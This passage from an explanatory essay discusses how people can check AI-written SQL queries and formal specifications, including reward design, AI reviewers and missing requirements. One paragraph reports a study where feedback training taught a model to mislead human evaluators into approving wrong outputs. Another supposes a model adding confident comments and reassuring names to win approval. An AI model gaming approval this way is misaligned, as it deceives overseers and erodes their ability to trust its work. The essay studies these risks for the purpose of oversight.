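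To reduce this problem, Zhu and Choi's team had a program search for a counterexample to each match, and reduced the reward if it found one. They also required the model to turn each piece of background information into a condition on the query and check that the query met it. In a small test, the share of failures caused by ignoring background information fell from 8 of 33 to 1 of 23. Both changes reward correctness more reliably, but neither rewards readable queries.

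Simply rewarding short queries could do harm. When experts corrected the training data, the average number of subqueries per query almost tripled, and queries used 14% more tables. Wrong queries are often simpler because they leave something out, as the faulty net sales query does.

Another option is to reward the queries that people approve, but people can approve a wrong query because it looks right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested training on human feedback for question answering and programming. The researchers compared people's judgements of the model's outputs with the correct answers, before and after training. Approval rose more than correctness, and people became more likely to accept wrong outputs.

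A model trained this way on queries might learn to add confident comments and names such as `verified_refunds`. To avoid this, a developer could reward the model when people judge its queries correctly, whether that means accepting or rejecting them. The developer would need some queries whose correctness is already known, just as the prover-verifier method needs known answers.

### AI reviewers

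If people can't read everything, AI models can do some of the reading. An AI reviewer may be right about most of the errors it reports and still miss many. Zhu and Choi's team had a reviewer based on OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, look for errors in questions, background information and SQL. Of the examples it flagged, 90.6% contained an error, but it flagged only 24.5% of all the examples that contained one.

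A reviewer like this gives little assurance about the queries it doesn't flag. Suppose 70 of 1,000 queries are wrong and the reviewer performs equally well on them. It would find about 17 of the wrong queries and miss 53. Among the queries it doesn't flag, 5.4% would be wrong, compared with 7% before the review. The flagged queries are well worth a person's time, but the absence of a flag isn't enough reason to approve the others.

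The human experts also needed checking, since a second expert rejected 16.2% of the first corrections. Each expert studied an example before reading the AI's report, so that they wouldn't just look where the AI had looked. Companies could follow the same order for their most important queries.

The agents that audited CLEVER did much better. Claude's findings, with one addition by the researchers, identified 81 faulty problems. Working separately, GPT-5.4 found fault with the reference specification or its definitions in 76 of them, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 62. GPT-5.4 also raised eight alarms about the 80 remaining problems, five of them over descriptions that people could reasonably read in two ways. These rates may overstate how well the agents did, because an error that all the models missed would not be among the 81.

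The CLEVER audit used newer models, shorter problems and a different procedure, so its results don't show that formal specifications are easier for AI to review than SQL. The comparison also can't show whether declarative input helps, because SQL is declarative too. To find out, researchers would have to plant the same errors in SQL and in Python and give both to the same AI reviewer.

A more practical reason to expect some benefit is that an AI reviewer can often support its objection to a query or specification with evidence that a machine can test. For the faulty net sales query, it could present an order with two refunds as a counterexample, which a person can check in a minute whether or not they trust the reviewer. Ye and colleagues built a similar process into Vero, where an agent may submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that two specifications contradict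 each other. The process revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But such proofs cannot reveal that a consistent specification is not what people wanted.

In experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over time, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. A reviewer built on a different model might therefore be more useful to an organisation than a second copy of the agent.

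### Where specifications fall short

The hardest error to find is a missing requirement. TLA+ is a language for describing how systems behave over time. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) warns that a well-formed specification can leave out a fairness rule, which ensures that a system eventually handles every waiting task. Without this rule, a refund system could satisfy its specification while leaving one customer's request in the queue forever. Chlipala's imaginary competitor is useful here because it prompts people to ask what a hostile programmer could do without violating the specification.

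AI can suggest other readings of a request, but it may not think of the right one. For 105 problems in CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write a specification for every reasonable reading of the description. It wrote 290, and only 15 matched the reference specification. Many of the references were wrong, but Claude matched only nine of the 24 sound ones. An agent that offers a manager four definitions of net sales might likewise omit the one the manager has in mind.

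Names can mislead people in specifications as easily as in code. The false statement about whole numbers was named `FermatsLastTheorem`. A mathematician would probably read the one line beneath that name, but might not open a definition called `SporadicGroup` that runs to hundreds of lines. A reviewer can ask an AI to replace the important names with neutral ones and then explain what the specification requires. If the explanation doesn't match the original name, the definition needs a closer look.

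Specifications can also become too numerous to read. Hales mentions a project that aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code, whose founder asks people to imagine the next trillion lines. If people had to read only about 0.013% of those lines, the same share as in the classification of finite simple groups, they would still have to read 130 million.

Shared definitions are the best way to reduce how much people must read. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, contains over 100,000 definitions, and experts check them carefully. Someone checking what a theorem says may need to read just a few new lines if it uses only these definitions. A company's semantic layer, which holds shared definitions for its data, can do the same for its queries. In both cases, an error in one definition can spread to the work that uses it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How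 to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a rushed effort to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

Finally, some work has no precise specification. Chlipala includes privacy and ease of use among the things that people easily misspecify. It is even harder to specify a good explanation of why sales fell in North, or a reply that will calm an angry customer. An organisation can specify parts of such work, for example that every figure in the explanation must come from a query and that no reply may promise a refund above 100. Software can enforce those rules on every document. Someone still has to judge whether the explanation is convincing and the reply is kind, and if there are ten thousand documents, that person can read only a random sample and the few where a mistake would do the most harm.
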